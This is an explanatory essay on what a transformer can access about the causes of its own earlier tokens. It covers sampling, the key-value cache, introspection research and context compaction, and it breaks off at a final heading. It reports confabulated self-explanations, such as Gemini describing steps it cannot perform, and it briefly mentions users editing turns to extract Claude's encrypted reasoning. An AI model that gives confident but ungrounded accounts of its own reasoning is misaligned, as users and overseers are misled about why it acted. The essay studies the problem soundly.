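# What a transformer can access about the causes of its own earlier tokens

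## How a model produces a word and is later asked about it

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. The standard design is the transformer, introduced in 2017. To write a reply, a chatbot computes the probabilities, picks one piece of text, adds it to the end, and repeats the process.

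People who use chatbots often ask about something in an earlier reply, such as a choice of word or a recommendation. The model produces its explanation the same way it produced the reply, and the explanation can be convincing whether or not it is accurate. Whether the model can trace the real causes of its earlier words depends on what record of them remains. The earlier text is still available, as is much of the internal computation behind it, in a form that later computation can read, but the random number that settled each word choice is not kept. Researchers discuss such explanations as "introspection", a term borrowed from the study of human minds, and disagree about what should count as introspection.

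### From context to token

Models handle text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. The whole sequence of tokens that a model receives when it computes the next one is its context, and each token has a position in it. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) uses the example context "So long and thanks for". The network uses the context to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard function converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one, called the next-token distribution. In the textbook's illustration, "all" gets 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08.

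Ordinary software outside the network then selects a token. The simplest rule, greedy decoding, always takes the most probable one. Jurafsky and Martin report that practitioners avoid it with large models because it produces generic, repetitive text. Usually the software samples instead. It generates a random number, the draw, and uses it to select a token in proportion to the probabilities, so "the" would come up about a third of the time. An operator can also set a temperature, which flattens or sharpens the distribution before the draw. The software adds the selected token to the context, and the network runs again on the longer sequence.

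Each token starts as a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step mixes in information from other positions, and then a feedforward step transforms the result at each position separately. In the same textbook's chapter on transformers, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) give 96 layers for the large version of OpenAI's GPT-3 and 126 for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The numbers the network computes at each position and layer are its activations. It uses the top layer's vector at the last position to score candidates for the next token.

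*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the vector at each position the residual stream. Each layer reads from the stream and adds its own result, so the stream at any layer is the sum of the original token vector and everything earlier layers have added. The stream only carries information between layers, and what one layer adds stays there unless a later layer removes it. In the early layers the stream represents the token at that position, but by the final layers, as Jurafsky and Martin note, it usually represents the next token. In the final layers at the last position of a question, the network therefore already holds something like a forecast of the first word of the answer.

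Information passes from one position to another only through attention. In "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired", another of the textbook's examples, the network has to bring in information from "chicken" to represent "it" properly. An attention layer computes a query at the reading position, here "it", and a key and a value at every source position, including "chicken" and "road". The better a key matches the query, the more of that position's value is added to the stream at the reading position. Each layer runs many of these operations in parallel, each called an attention head, and Elhage and colleagues describe the basic action of a head as moving information from one token's stream into another's. A position can read only from itself and earlier positions.

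The software keeps keys and values in memory, in a store called the key-value cache, to avoid recomputing them each time the context grows by one token. The cache saves computing time, as Jurafsky and Martin explain, and it is also where the earlier computation remains available to a model that has to explain an earlier word. It contains only keys and values, not the probabilities of the next-token distribution or the draw from that distribution.

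### The question that comes afterwards

Suppose a user types "Name a drink" and, for simplicity, that the model has only three possible answers. The network assigns probabilities of 0.70 to tea, 0.25 to coffee and 0.05 to water. Random sampling from these probabilities selects water, so the reply is "Water." The user then asks, "Why did you say that?"

Chat software joins this question and the earlier turns into one text, usually behind a system prompt, a block of instructions that the developer silently places before the user's words. The context now holds the instructions, the request, the word "water" and the new question, and the network predicts what comes next. Its weights, the numbers fixed by training, have not changed. Comșa and Shanahan (2025) point out in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* that a developer could hand the conversation to a different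 model, which could carry on as if it had given the first answer itself. One could even think of every turn as a new instance of the model that starts from the history. However, a model that continues its own conversation has access to keys and values from the computation that led to "water", while a substitute has only what it computes from the transcript.

The model would probably reply to the user with something like "I chose water because it's healthy and almost everyone drinks it." That is a good reason to name water, but it may or may not have had anything to do with why the model produced the word. Finding out requires separating three kinds of cause.

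The token "water" had three causes. The first was the text, which consisted of the system prompt and the words "Name a drink" and is still in the context. If the system prompt had described a fitness coach, "water" would probably have had a better chance. The second was the computation, meaning the activations that the network produced from the text and that led to the probabilities 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. The computation doesn't appear in the transcript, but later positions can read much of it through the cache. The third was the random draw, which happened once, outside the network, and left no trace except the token itself.

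The user is also asking two questions at once, why water had any chance of appearing and why it appeared instead of tea. The text, the computation and the operator's settings together explain why water had a chance. The settings matter because greedy decoding would have ruled water out, and the common practice of discarding the least likely tokens before the draw might have done so too. The text and the computation do not explain why water appeared instead of tea, because they would have been exactly the same if tea had appeared. In a hundred runs of the same request, about seventy replies would be tea, twenty-five coffee and five water, and nothing before the draw would distinguish one run from another. The draw is therefore the contrastive cause, which is what made this token appear instead of a particular alternative.

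The contrastive cause of a reply can change with the alternative it is compared to. If the user asks why the reply was "water" and not "Paris", the cause is in the text, which required a drink. If the user asks why it was not "petrol", which is also a liquid, the cause is in the computation, because training has left petrol with almost no probability as something to drink. The random draw explains only why the reply was not tea or coffee. So "because it's healthy" could be a fair if partial account of water's 0.05 probability, provided that associations with health did raise its score. It does not explain why the reply was not tea, because tea was still fourteen times as probable as water, whatever the network computed about health. A confabulation is a plausible account of causes that does not derive from those causes and is given without intent to deceive.

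### What should count as access

Comșa and Shanahan's "lightweight" definition of introspection is the least demanding. A model's report about itself meets this definition if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process links that state to the report. They don't require the process to be direct or private, following philosophers who hold that people learn about their own minds in much the same way as they learn about other people's.

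Comșa and Shanahan tested the definition on Google's Gemini models. When asked for a poem about elephants and a description of its creative process, Gemini listed six steps, including reading the poem aloud several times, which it cannot do. Comșa and Shanahan attribute this description to imitation of human writers. They then asked Gemini to write a sentence about elephants and judge from that sentence whether its temperature was high or low. At a low setting, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals on Earth and judged the temperature low. At a high setting, it wrote about "relentless hordes" and judged the temperature high. The network has no direct access to its temperature, but the temperature affected the sentence, which in turn affected the judgement. Comșa and Shanahan consider this causal chain enough to meet the definition.

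In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) think that a causal link between a state and an accurate report of it is far too little for introspection. They imagine an experimenter who takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows the person the thermometer on waking. The person can then correctly report whether they have a fever, and the fever is a cause of the report, yet hardly anyone would call this introspection. They therefore require privileged access, meaning that the process must be more reliable than any process that takes no more computation and is available to a third party without special knowledge of the situation. Their reason is practical, since a self-report adds nothing if an outside evaluator can do as well by reading the output.

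They also reran the temperature task with four models from the GPT-4 and Gemini families. The models nearly always reported a high temperature when the prompt asked for a "crazy" sentence and a low one when it asked for a "factual" sentence, regardless of the actual setting. Models judged their own sentences no more accurately than other models did, and neither did better than chance. This weakens the elephant example even on Comșa and Shanahan's terms, since their definition also requires accuracy. The disagreement over definitions remains, because a model that could read temperature well from its own text would still satisfy one definition but not the other.

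*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2025) uses four criteria to judge whether a model's description of its own internal state is introspective. The first two require the description to be accurate and grounded, meaning that it would have been different if the state had been different. Lindsey's example of an accurate but ungrounded report is a model that describes itself as a transformer because it was trained to, not because it inspected its own architecture. The third criterion, internality, requires that the state influence the report without going through the model's own sampled output. A model that infers from its strange earlier replies that someone has tampered with it fails this criterion.

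Lindsey's fourth criterion, metacognitive representation, requires that a model internally represent a thought as a thought before reporting it. Suppose an experimenter asks a model what it is thinking about while stimulating the neurons that push it towards the word "love". The model may well begin "I am thinking about", as the question invites, and then output "love" because that is now the most likely next word. The report is accurate, grounded and internal, but it fails the fourth criterion because nothing in the network represented the thought as a thought before the word came out. Lindsey concedes that the experiments give only indirect evidence of such a representation. They use concept injection, in which the experimenter adds a vector that stands for a concept to the model's activations and looks for changes in its reports. The model has to say whether it notices an injected thought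 before it names one, so a push towards a word is not enough to produce a correct answer.

*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) uses the same four criteria and notes that injection satisfies internality by design, because it changes the activations but not the visible input. The drink example lacks this safeguard, because the model can read the word "water" in its context. Anyone who claims that a report about the word rests on internal information has to rule out the simpler explanation that the model relied on the visible text.

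Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that privileged access is necessary for introspection but not sufficient. A language model uses its hidden activations for everything it does, including tasks nobody calls introspection, such as classifying the sentiment of a review. They therefore also require second-order computation, meaning representations that are about the model's other representations, and they doubt that accuracy alone could ever demonstrate it. A one-line rule that printed "my activations were altered" whenever the activations grew unusually large could detect tampering reliably without any such representations. Their requirement is close to Lindsey's fourth criterion, but they demand stronger evidence that a model meets it.

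Some of the dispute over how much models can introspect is about these definitions. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) defines introspection as hidden reasoning over a model's own policy, roughly its tendencies to respond in certain ways, and reports privileged access in frontier models. Singh and colleagues apply their two conditions and find the current evidence insufficient. An overview, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), calls the results on privileged access mixed.

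### Three verdicts on a glass of water

The definitions classify the model's reply differently when the user asks about the water. Suppose the operator had set a high temperature and the model replies, "My temperature is probably high, since water is an unusual pick." If the model reached this by reading its own answer, Comșa and Shanahan can accept it, because the high temperature made water more likely and the model inferred the temperature from that word. Lindsey would reject it because the temperature influenced the reply through the sampled token. Song and colleagues would also reject it, because anyone with the transcript could have made the same guess.

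Now suppose the reply is "Tea was the more likely answer", and that it draws on activations from before the word "water" appeared. This reply meets Comșa and Shanahan's criterion. It also meets Lindsey's if the network had already represented tea as the more likely answer before saying so. Song and colleagues' criterion requires the model to have an advantage over people who read the transcript. It has none if most people would have guessed tea, but it does if this particular model leans towards tea in a way that nobody could guess.

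Whether a model can report its own word probabilities better than an outsider can depends on what the outsider has access to. Somebody with a copy of the weights could run the network once over "Name a drink" and read off all three probabilities exactly, with less computation than the model spends on a sentence of explanation. No self-report about the distribution could be more accurate than that. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by giving the outsider only the model's input and output texts. It compares the model to a hungry person, who knows of the hunger directly while everyone else has to go by outward signs. Comparing the model with an outsider who sees only text seems more useful for a chat user, who doesn't have the weights.

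Lindsey's definition can also be the strictest of the three. Suppose the user asks "Which drink did you nearly say?" and the model outputs "Tea" only because its earlier activations still push towards that word. If nobody could have guessed tea from the text, the report shows privileged access, and it is accurate and causally linked to the state. It still fails Lindsey's fourth criterion, for the same reason "love" did.

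The correct answer to the contrastive question is that a random draw happened to land on "water". A model can say this because its training text describes how language models sample. But with sampling switched off, it would have answered "tea" and could then have given the same explanation, falsely. In neither case would the explanation depend on how the word was actually chosen, and an outsider who had read about sampling could give it too. Aoki and colleagues list the sampling process among the internal states to which a model might have privileged access. The draw does not belong on that list, because the random number stays in the software around the network, where no later position can read it.

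## What later positions can read from earlier computation

Later positions can read the computation that produced "water" only through the key-value cache, and only while the software keeps the cache. The attention formula determines which parts of that computation they can read.

### The reading rule

In every layer, each attention head multiplies the residual stream at each position by three matrices that training has fixed. The results are that position's query, key and value. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, write the output of a head at reading position i as a weighted sum of values:

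output(i) = Σ weight(i, j) × value(j), over all positions j up to i

weight(i, j) = exp(query(i) · key(j)) ÷ Σ exp(query(i) · key(k)), over all positions k up to i

The dot product, query · key, is a single number that is larger when the two match better. The exponentials make every weight positive, and the division makes the weights at a reading position add up to one. Real models first rescale the stream and the dot products, which makes no difference here.

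A later position reads earlier computation through keys and values. Layer l computes these from the stream as it enters layer l, so they reflect only what the layers below have added. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) writes the whole architecture as one recursion with this property, in which the stream at a position after layer k depends only on the streams after layer k − 1 at that position and all earlier ones.

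In a model with L layers, a later position can therefore read the source position's token vector and its stream after each layer up to L − 1. It cannot read the stream after layer L, because no later layer turns that vector into keys and values. For the same reason, it cannot read the scores and probabilities that the network computes from that vector.

The cache also doesn't store earlier queries or attention weights. They still affect the keys and values cached in later layers, because each head adds its output to the residual stream and the next layer computes its keys and values from that stream. A later position can read what an earlier position gathered from the text, but it has no direct record of where the earlier position attended.

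### A model with four layers

The relevant source position for "water" is the one just before it, usually a marker that opens the model's turn, where the network computed the probabilities 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. The position of "water" itself comes after the draw, and the network uses it to predict what comes next.

Suppose the model has only four layers and is computing the first word of its explanation. Each layer at the new position reads one state of the source position:

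| Layer at the reading position | What it reads at the source position | Full layers left afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The token's original vector | 3 |
| 2 | The stream after layer 1 | 2 |
| 3 | The stream after layer 2 | 1 |
| 4 | The stream after layer 3 | 0 |
| None | The stream after layer 4, and the scores | – |

Results from early layers are easier for later positions to use than results from late layers. If layer 1 at the source position detects that the request is about drinks, this result usually stays in the stream, and layers 2, 3 and 4 at the later position can all read it. Only layer 4 can read a result that first appears after layer 3.

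The leaning towards tea probably forms late, since the stream usually represents the next token only in the final layers. Suppose it forms in layer 3 and layer 4 turns it into a probability of 0.70. The later position cannot read the 0.70 at all, but its own layer 4 can read the leaning. Only that layer's feedforward step and the scoring of candidates then remain. They may be enough to make "tea" a more likely next word, but they leave very little computation for comparing tea with water, working out that water was less likely, and putting this into words.

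Positions in between can't pass the leaning on. One of them could read it in layer 4, but that is the last layer, so the position would write the result to its own stream where no other position can read it. Each attention read moves information up a layer, and nothing inside the network moves it back down.

Information read in a late layer can return to layer 1 only through the output. If the late reading makes the model write "tea" in its explanation, that word enters the context as a new token, and later positions can process it from layer 1. By then, anyone who reads the transcript has the word too. Each token the model writes also gives it another attempt, because every new position reads the source states again with its own four layers.

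Larger models have more layers, but the same rule applies. Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers, so later positions can read a result that first appears in the output of layer 120 only in their last six layers.

### How many routes there are, and how much they carry

In a 2025 X post called *How information flows through transformers*, the pseudonymous writer janus argued that language models can in principle introspect on their earlier computation. Information can move up through the layers in the residual stream and across to later positions through keys and values, in any order, so a past state can reach a later one by a very large number of routes. janus counts C(m+n, n) routes over a distance of m positions and n layers, which is the number of ways to order m steps across and n steps up.

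In the four-layer model, suppose information starts in the layer 1 keys and values at the source position, and the attention step of layer 4 reads it ten positions later, so m is 10 and n is 3. In each of layers 1, 2 and 3, the information can stay at its position or move to a later one. A route specifies which of the eleven positions the information occupies after each of these three layers. There are C(13, 3) = 286 such routes. For a thousand positions and a hundred layers, the number has more than 140 digits.

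The count of routes is correct, and so is the conclusion that the architecture permits access to earlier states. Janus treats how models actually use this access as a separate question, but also suspects that so much redundancy helps preserve past states faithfully. The number of routes gives little support to that suspicion.

Adding routes does not make the computation longer. All 286 routes pass through the same four layers, at one position or another, so even together they cannot carry out a calculation that needs five layers in succession. This is why the leaning towards tea can depend on a huge number of routes and still arrive too late for the network to do much with it.

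Where the routes meet, attention adds their contributions into one vector of fixed length, so they are also not separate channels. Every route out of the source position passes through a key or a value. These are learned projections of the stream, so training determines what they keep. If no head's key or value preserves a piece of information, none of the routes carries it to a later position.

How much of the residual stream the values could preserve depends on the model. In the small GPT-2 that Wu and colleagues used, the stream has 768 numbers, and each layer has 12 heads with values of 64 numbers each. Together, the values are as long as the stream, so they could in principle preserve everything in it, as janus says. Many newer models save memory by having several heads share keys and values. Llama 3 70B has a stream of 8,192 numbers, but its values total only 1,024 numbers per layer,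 so no single layer can pass on the whole stream through its values.

*Attention weight is not information flow* (2026) cautions against relying on attention weights to see what a model reads, because a head multiplies each weight by a value that can be close to zero. If a head gives one position a weight of 0.9 and a value of 0.1, and another a weight of 0.1 and a value of 5, the second contributes over five times as much. The post describes a model that looks up one bit in a memory. With a larger memory, attention barely concentrated on the correct cell for most addresses, but flipping the bit showed that the model was still doing the lookup. A better method is patching, in which the experimenter copies activations from one run of the model into another and checks whether the output changes.

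Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) come close to testing janus's conclusion directly in *Latent Introspection*. They used concept injection on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model with 64 layers. They added a concept vector in layers 21 to 42 while building the cache for a first message and a fixed, nearly empty reply. Then they removed the vector and asked the model about it in a second message. The visible text was the same with and without the injection, so a difference in the model's response could come only from the cached keys and values.

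In one version of the experiment, the model had to pick the injected concept from a numbered list of nine. Perfect identification would have given 3.17 bits of information about the concept, and blind guessing would have given none. With the most favourable of 24 prompts, the residual stream near the top of the network contained 1.66 bits. It identified "programming" almost every time that was the concept, but never identified "cats" or "bread". Later positions therefore do read more than the text, although an injected vector is a strong, artificial signal, and a slight preference for tea over water may be much harder to detect.

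In the same experiment, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues used the logit lens, which applies the model's final scoring step to the stream at earlier layers. Later positions could read altered keys and values from the low twenties onwards, but the stream did not begin to favour the answer "yes, a concept was injected" until about layer 48. The lens shows only when the stream began to favour that answer, not when the information arrived. Still, if turning an altered state into an answer takes this many layers, a state that first becomes readable in layer 60 of 64 has little chance of being described in the next word.

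One of the prompts in this experiment contained a summary of janus's argument. vgel.me's *Small Models Can Introspect, Too*, a blog post on an earlier version of the work, reports that after an injection of "cat" the probability of "yes" was 0.5% with a short prompt and 53% when the prompt included the summary and the abstract of Lindsey's paper. Filler text of the same length produced only 4%. Later results make it doubtful that the model learned where to look from the argument, or that the increase supports it. When Pearson-Vogel and colleagues asked more vaguely whether any concept seemed salient, filler text worked best. With Llama-3.3-70B, the document containing janus's argument lowered accuracy from 75% to 38%. Evidently, a state can be readable even when the model fails to put it into words.

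### What training leaves in the cache

The cache's actual contents, as opposed to what it could hold, depend on what the network has learned to compute at each position.

During training, the network predicts the next token at every position in a text, and gradient descent adjusts the weights to reduce the errors. Later positions read from earlier ones, so their errors depend partly on what the network computed at those earlier positions. Training can therefore reward computation at one position that doesn't help predict the next token but helps predict a much later one.

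Wu and colleagues call this pre-caching. They contrast it with a simpler possibility, breadcrumbs, in which the network computes only what it needs for the next token and this happens to be useful later. Both would leave information that later positions can read. Breadcrumbs are the information used to predict the next token, which is what somebody asking about "water" wants to know, whereas pre-cached information may not have influenced the word at all.

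To tell the two apart, Wu and colleagues trained "myopic" models by blocking the part of the gradient that runs from an error back to the computation at earlier positions. A myopic model can still read earlier positions, but it isn't trained to prepare information there for later ones. If it does much worse than an ordinary model, pre-caching must matter.

Wu and colleagues first tried an artificial task that rewards computing values in advance. Each position receives a random number x. The correct output is usually x, but sometimes it is the sum of sin(10x) over the ten preceding positions. A two-layer network can hardly compute ten sines at once when the sum is needed, so it does best to compute one at each position beforehand. The ordinary models did this, even when the sum came up only 1% of the time. In that case, their scaled error was 0.096, compared with 1.10 for the myopic models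 and 1.26 for always answering zero. Wu and colleagues could also read the sine off the ordinary models' activations after the first layer, at a position where it was not yet needed.

They found quite different results on natural language, where they trained small GPT-2 models from scratch and measured the average surprisal per token (lower is better). It was 3.28 for the ordinary model, 3.40 for the myopic one, and 5.33 for a model that could not read earlier positions at all. The myopic model kept about 94% of the benefit of reading earlier positions, even though its earlier positions were not trained to help later ones. In these models, most of what later positions use is breadcrumbs.

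In 2024, Wu and colleagues repeated the comparison on Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, which were small even then. From 70 million parameters upwards, the gap widened with size. Today's leading models are far larger, so they may well pre-cache more than these results suggest.

Rofin and colleagues took up the question for individual features, meaning directions in the stream that represent something in particular. They call a feature useless for the next token if an ideal predictor could do without it. They then ask how training could produce such features, and divide the gradient into three parts that add up to the whole:

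- The direct part comes from the error in predicting the next token and runs through the stream at the position in question.
- The pre-cached part comes from errors at later positions and also runs through that stream.
- The shared part does not run through it at all. The network uses the same weights at every position, so if a feature is worth computing somewhere else, the network tends to compute it here too.

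The shared part, which was not in Wu and colleagues' analysis, turned out to be important. Rofin and colleagues trained a network on transcripts of the board game Othello, where the next token is a legal move. The network represented even the squares that did not affect which moves were legal at a given point, though less accurately than the others. The direct part of the gradient had no measurable effect on how it learned these squares. The pre-cached and shared parts both helped, and the shared part seems to have helped more. A state can therefore contain plenty of readable information that neither caused the next token nor serves any later purpose.

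Suppose a later position can read an association between water and health in the state before the word "water". That association may have raised the probability of "water", or the network may have computed it only because it helps with predictions elsewhere. Reading the state would not be enough to tell these cases apart, and so would not be enough to explain why the model produced the word.

Rofin and colleagues also trained tiny language models on simple children's stories. The loss was 2.53 for ordinary models and 3.29 for myopic ones, a much larger gap than Wu and colleagues found with GPT-2. Model size can't explain the difference, because the tiny models were smaller than GPT-2 and the gap grows with size in the Pythia models. The data or training details are a more likely cause. Despite the large gap, the tiny models learned parts of speech and grammatical relations mostly from the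 direct part of the gradient. Pre-caching mattered for a less local feature, a token's distance from the start of the story.

Repeating this analysis on a large model would mean training it again, so they used a simpler measurement on Google's Gemma 2 2B. They removed one feature at one position and compared the total effect on later predictions with the effect on the next prediction. The text stayed the same, so the later predictions could change only through keys and values. The ratio of the two effects shows how much later predictions rely on a feature compared with the next prediction. Features with very high or very low ratios were more often about code or other formal structure than those in between.

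Rofin and colleagues also tested whether pre-caching explains why researchers can sometimes predict words several tokens ahead from a model's activations. If it did, predictors of future tokens should draw mainly on high-ratio features, but they drew more on low-ratio ones at every distance up to five tokens. The researchers take this as strong evidence that the predictions rely on breadcrumbs, which arise because nearby words often depend on similar features. On that view, a sign of "healthy" in the state before "water" would not show that the model had planned to talk about health.

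### How a later question retrieves a stored state

A state can be in the cache without affecting an answer. To retrieve it from among thousands of others, a later position needs a query that matches its key. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira et al., 2025) traces in detail how this works in one kind of task.

In one experiment, Llama-3-70B-Instruct answered questions about short stories. In one story, Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee, and neither can see what the other does. The model then has to answer what Carla believes the cup contains. Because the question comes after the story, the model cannot use it while processing the story, so it has to store the story in a form that suits many possible questions.

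It does this with what Prakash and colleagues call ordering IDs, which mark each character, object and drink as the first or second of its kind. The retrieval then takes two steps:

1. At the word "coffee", the network has stored the IDs of Carla and the cup together with the ID of the drink. The question mentions Carla and the cup, so copies of their IDs reach the last position before the answer. There they form a query that matches the key at "coffee", and attention brings back the drink's ID, "second drink".
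2. The last position now uses "second drink" in a query of its own. This again matches the key at "coffee", and attention brings back the word itself.

Prakash and colleagues call each step a lookback. The copy that stays in the story is the address, the copy that arrives with the question is the pointer, and whatever attention retrieves is the payload. The first step's payload is an ID, which becomes the pointer for the second.

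The evidence comes from patching. In a second story, Carla first fills a cup with tea, then Bob fills a bottle with water. The correct answer is now "tea", the first drink. The experimenters copied the stream at the last position from this run into the run with beer and coffee, one layer at a time. When they copied it after layer 56, the model answered "tea", as expected if the stream already contained the word. When they copied it at a layer between 34 and 52, the model answered "beer", which is wrong for both stories. The copied stream must have contained the pointer "first drink", which the model then used to retrieve the first drink of the original story. The experimenters found consistent results across 80 pairs of stories and the same mechanism in Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.1-405B.

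A variant in which the story also states whether one character can observe the other shows that the address and pointer have to match. Prakash and colleagues replaced the states at the sentence about observation, at the question, or at both. In layers 24 to 31, replacing only one of them had no effect on the answer, while replacing both changed it. They could not establish exactly what this lookback retrieves, but suspect that it is the observed character's ID.

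Answering "Why did you say that?" about "water" would need a similar mechanism. The question would have to produce a query that matches a key at the position before "water", and the value there would have to include the leaning towards tea. The architecture allows this, but in the stories, every payload that the team identified was either a word of the text or its place in the order, and a reader could have worked out both from the transcript alone. Tracking who put what into which cup helps a network predict ordinary text far more than attaching an address to a word that it favoured but the draw did not select.

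Lookbacks also use up layers. In Llama-3-70B, which has 80 layers, the word "coffee" reached the last position only after layer 56, so a later position could read the model's forming answer there only from about layer 57 onwards. The second step in the story took place between layers 52 and 56, so one further lookback would fit into the remaining 24 layers. If a model had to retrieve the favoured word, compare it with the word that appeared and then look up what had favoured it, it would probably have to write down some intermediate results.

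## What is lost when the context is rebuilt, shortened or moved

The user may ask "Why did you say that?" a day later, after the software has deleted the cache to free memory. The model can still answer because the software runs the whole conversation through it again, which rebuilds the cache. OpenAI describes each request to its models as "independent and stateless", so the earlier turns must be sent with every new question or loaded from storage. Rebuilding the cache loses almost nothing as long as the text is complete. The serious losses come from changes to the text, to what attention can reach, or to the model.

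### The cache as saved work

Given the same tokens and weights, the network computes the same activations. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on why AI agents behave differently from run to run, call this calculation deterministic, provided that the hardware and software also handle the numbers in the same way. Later tokens don't change the activations at earlier positions, because no position has access to the tokens after it. Rerunning the conversation therefore reproduces the activations at the position before "water", including the leaning towards tea, even though "water" and the user's question now follow it.

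The tokens and the weights determine everything in the cache, so a fresh copy of the model on another computer, given the same tokens, has all the information the original had. The original may still have more information about its answer than somebody who has only the transcript, but any such copy has the same advantage.

A generated token therefore leaves the same activations as an identical token that someone else typed in the same place. Suppose a developer writes "Water." into the model's turn, which is called prefill, and then asks the model why it said that. The keys and values are the same as if the model had sampled "Water." itself. Activations at later positions may reflect that the word was unlikely, but it was equally unlikely in both cases. If the user types "Water." in their own message instead, different markers surround it and the activations differ.

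In practice, the rebuilt numbers can differ slightly from the originals. Computers round their results, so a long sum depends slightly on the order of the additions, and this order changes when software processes a whole text at once instead of extending a cache token by token. Chodavarapu and Xu (2026), in *The Illusion of Equivalence*, compared the two methods in three small open models. The methods disagreed on about 1% of tokens with 16-bit numbers, and never with 32-bit numbers, which are more precise. Chodavarapu and Xu also report that all 31,500 pairs of longer 16-bit replies differed somewhere. That figure is weaker evidence about rounding, because after one token differs, the two runs are continuing different texts.

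Rounding changes the most probable token only if two candidates are nearly tied, and tea at 0.70 is not close to coffee at 0.25. Hydari and Iqbal list other sources of small differences, such as which requests the hardware processes in the same batch. In the rare cases when two candidates are nearly tied under greedy decoding, one of these differences may have been the contrastive cause of a word, and the transcript contains no record of it.

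A cache rebuilt from the transcript is not equivalent to the original if someone altered the activations during generation. If Pearson-Vogel and colleagues had rebuilt the cache this way after injecting a concept, the injection would have been lost and the model would have had nothing to detect.

### Reasoning that leaves the context

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. Suppose a model is asked to "Name a drink" and first writes "Tea is the obvious answer, so I'll go for the simplest drink there is." The probability of the word "water" might then be 0.98 instead of 0.05. If this reasoning is still in the context when the user asks about the word, the model can read it.

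Whether it is still there depends on the model and the developer's settings. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a developer guide that covers its models up to late 2026, gives these defaults:

- Opus models from 4.5 onwards, Sonnet models from 4.6 onwards, Haiku 5.5 and the Fable and Mythos models keep the reasoning from all earlier turns.
- Older Opus and Sonnet models, and Haiku models up to 4.5, keep only the reasoning from the turn in progress.

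In the guide's example for the older models, a user asks about the weather in Paris, and the model reasons, calls a weather tool, reasons again and answers. When the user replies, the model receives the question, the tool call, its result and the answer, but none of its earlier reasoning.

OpenAI has changed its default in the same direction. Its models released before GPT-5.6 do not receive reasoning from earlier turns unless a developer changes the setting, where that is possible. GPT-5.6 models receive whatever earlier reasoning is available by default. Fireworks AI, which hosts models for other companies, supports both keeping and dropping earlier reasoning for models that its customers train.

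A model that keeps its reasoning by default can still lose it. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes a setting that clears all reasoning except from a chosen number of recent turns. On their newest models, OpenAI and Anthropic also check whether the text before the reasoning has changed. If a developer edits an earlier message, OpenAI drops the reasoning that followed it, while Anthropic returns an error unless the developer has chosen to drop the reasoning instead. Anthropic's help article *Preserved thinking* explains that people were editing earlier turns to make Claude print its encrypted reasoning, so that they could train other models on it.

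Removing the reasoning also changes the activations of the answer. Every key and value after the reasoning depended on it, so the software has to recompute them. The state at the position before "water" is now computed from "Name a drink" alone and gives water a probability of 0.05, although the word was almost certain when the model wrote it. The model explaining the answer has the request, the answer and a strong leaning towards tea that was not there when the word was written.

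When the reasoning stays in the context, the model can read text that the user can't. Neither company shows users the raw reasoning. They offer at most a summary, which Anthropic has a different model write. A model can therefore explain its answer better than an outside reader simply because it can read the hidden reasoning. By Lindsey's criteria this isn't introspection, since the reasoning is itself sampled output.

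### Summaries in place of the conversation

When a conversation becomes too long for the context, software can replace the older turns with a summary, which developers call compaction. According to Anthropic's *Compaction overview*, Claude writes the summary itself and the most recent turns can stay word for word. On models that check for edits, these turns can also keep their reasoning if the developer's application requests the summary, but they lose it if compaction starts automatically at a set length. OpenAI replaces the history with an encrypted item that carries "key prior state and reasoning" and is not meant for people to read.

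Suppose the summary reads "The user asked for a drink and the assistant suggested water." The model still has access to its answer and roughly what the question was, but it has lost the exact request, the original position before "water", and any sign of how much probability the network gave to tea. When the network processes the position before "water" in the summary, it predicts how a report of the conversation might continue rather than which drink to name.

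A summary can also introduce a false cause. If it reads "The assistant suggested water as a healthy option", the model will probably give health as its reason for suggesting water. That explanation will match the text in its context, but the reason may have first appeared when the model wrote the summary.

The full conversation may still exist outside the model's context. UK AISI's *Compaction* explains that in Inspect, the institute's testing software, compaction affects only the model's input, and the agent software keeps every message. An evaluator can then restore the original turns and ask again. If a chat service works the same way, the user may still see the word and its context on the screen while the model has only a one-line report of them.

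### Attention that doesn't reach back

In some models, a layer can be unable to attend to a position even though its token is still in the context. A layer with sliding-window attention attends only to a fixed number of the most recent positions. Gemma 2, one of the models in Chodavarapu and Xu's experiment, has such layers. Models often combine them with layers that attend to the whole context.

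If every layer has a window, information can travel further than one window, because a position in between can attend to it and pass it on in the next layer. In a model with L layers and a window of w positions, a result that first appears after layer k can travel at most about (L − k) × w positions. In the four-layer model with a window of 1,000, a token's original vector can influence positions up to 4,000 tokens later, but the leaning towards tea, which appears only after layer 3, can reach no further than 1,000. A model asked about "water" 2,000 tokens later might still have some information about the word and the request, but none about the leaning.

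Other designs compress the history. In *MEMENTO*, Kontonis, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained models to summarise each block of their reasoning, then stopped later positions from reading the original block. The summary's keys and values, which the network had computed while it could still read the full reasoning, stayed in the cache. To test whether they contained more than the summary's words, the researchers recomputed them without the reasoning, keeping the words the same. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, fell from 66.1% to 50.8%.

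The cache in this design holds information that cannot be recomputed from the remaining text, although it could be recomputed from the original text, which included the reasoning. A model that explains an answer under these conditions has the summary and some trace of the reasoning behind the answer. The trace evidently helps the model solve problems, but the experiment did not test whether the model could accurately describe the lost reasoning.

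### A different model, or a new chat

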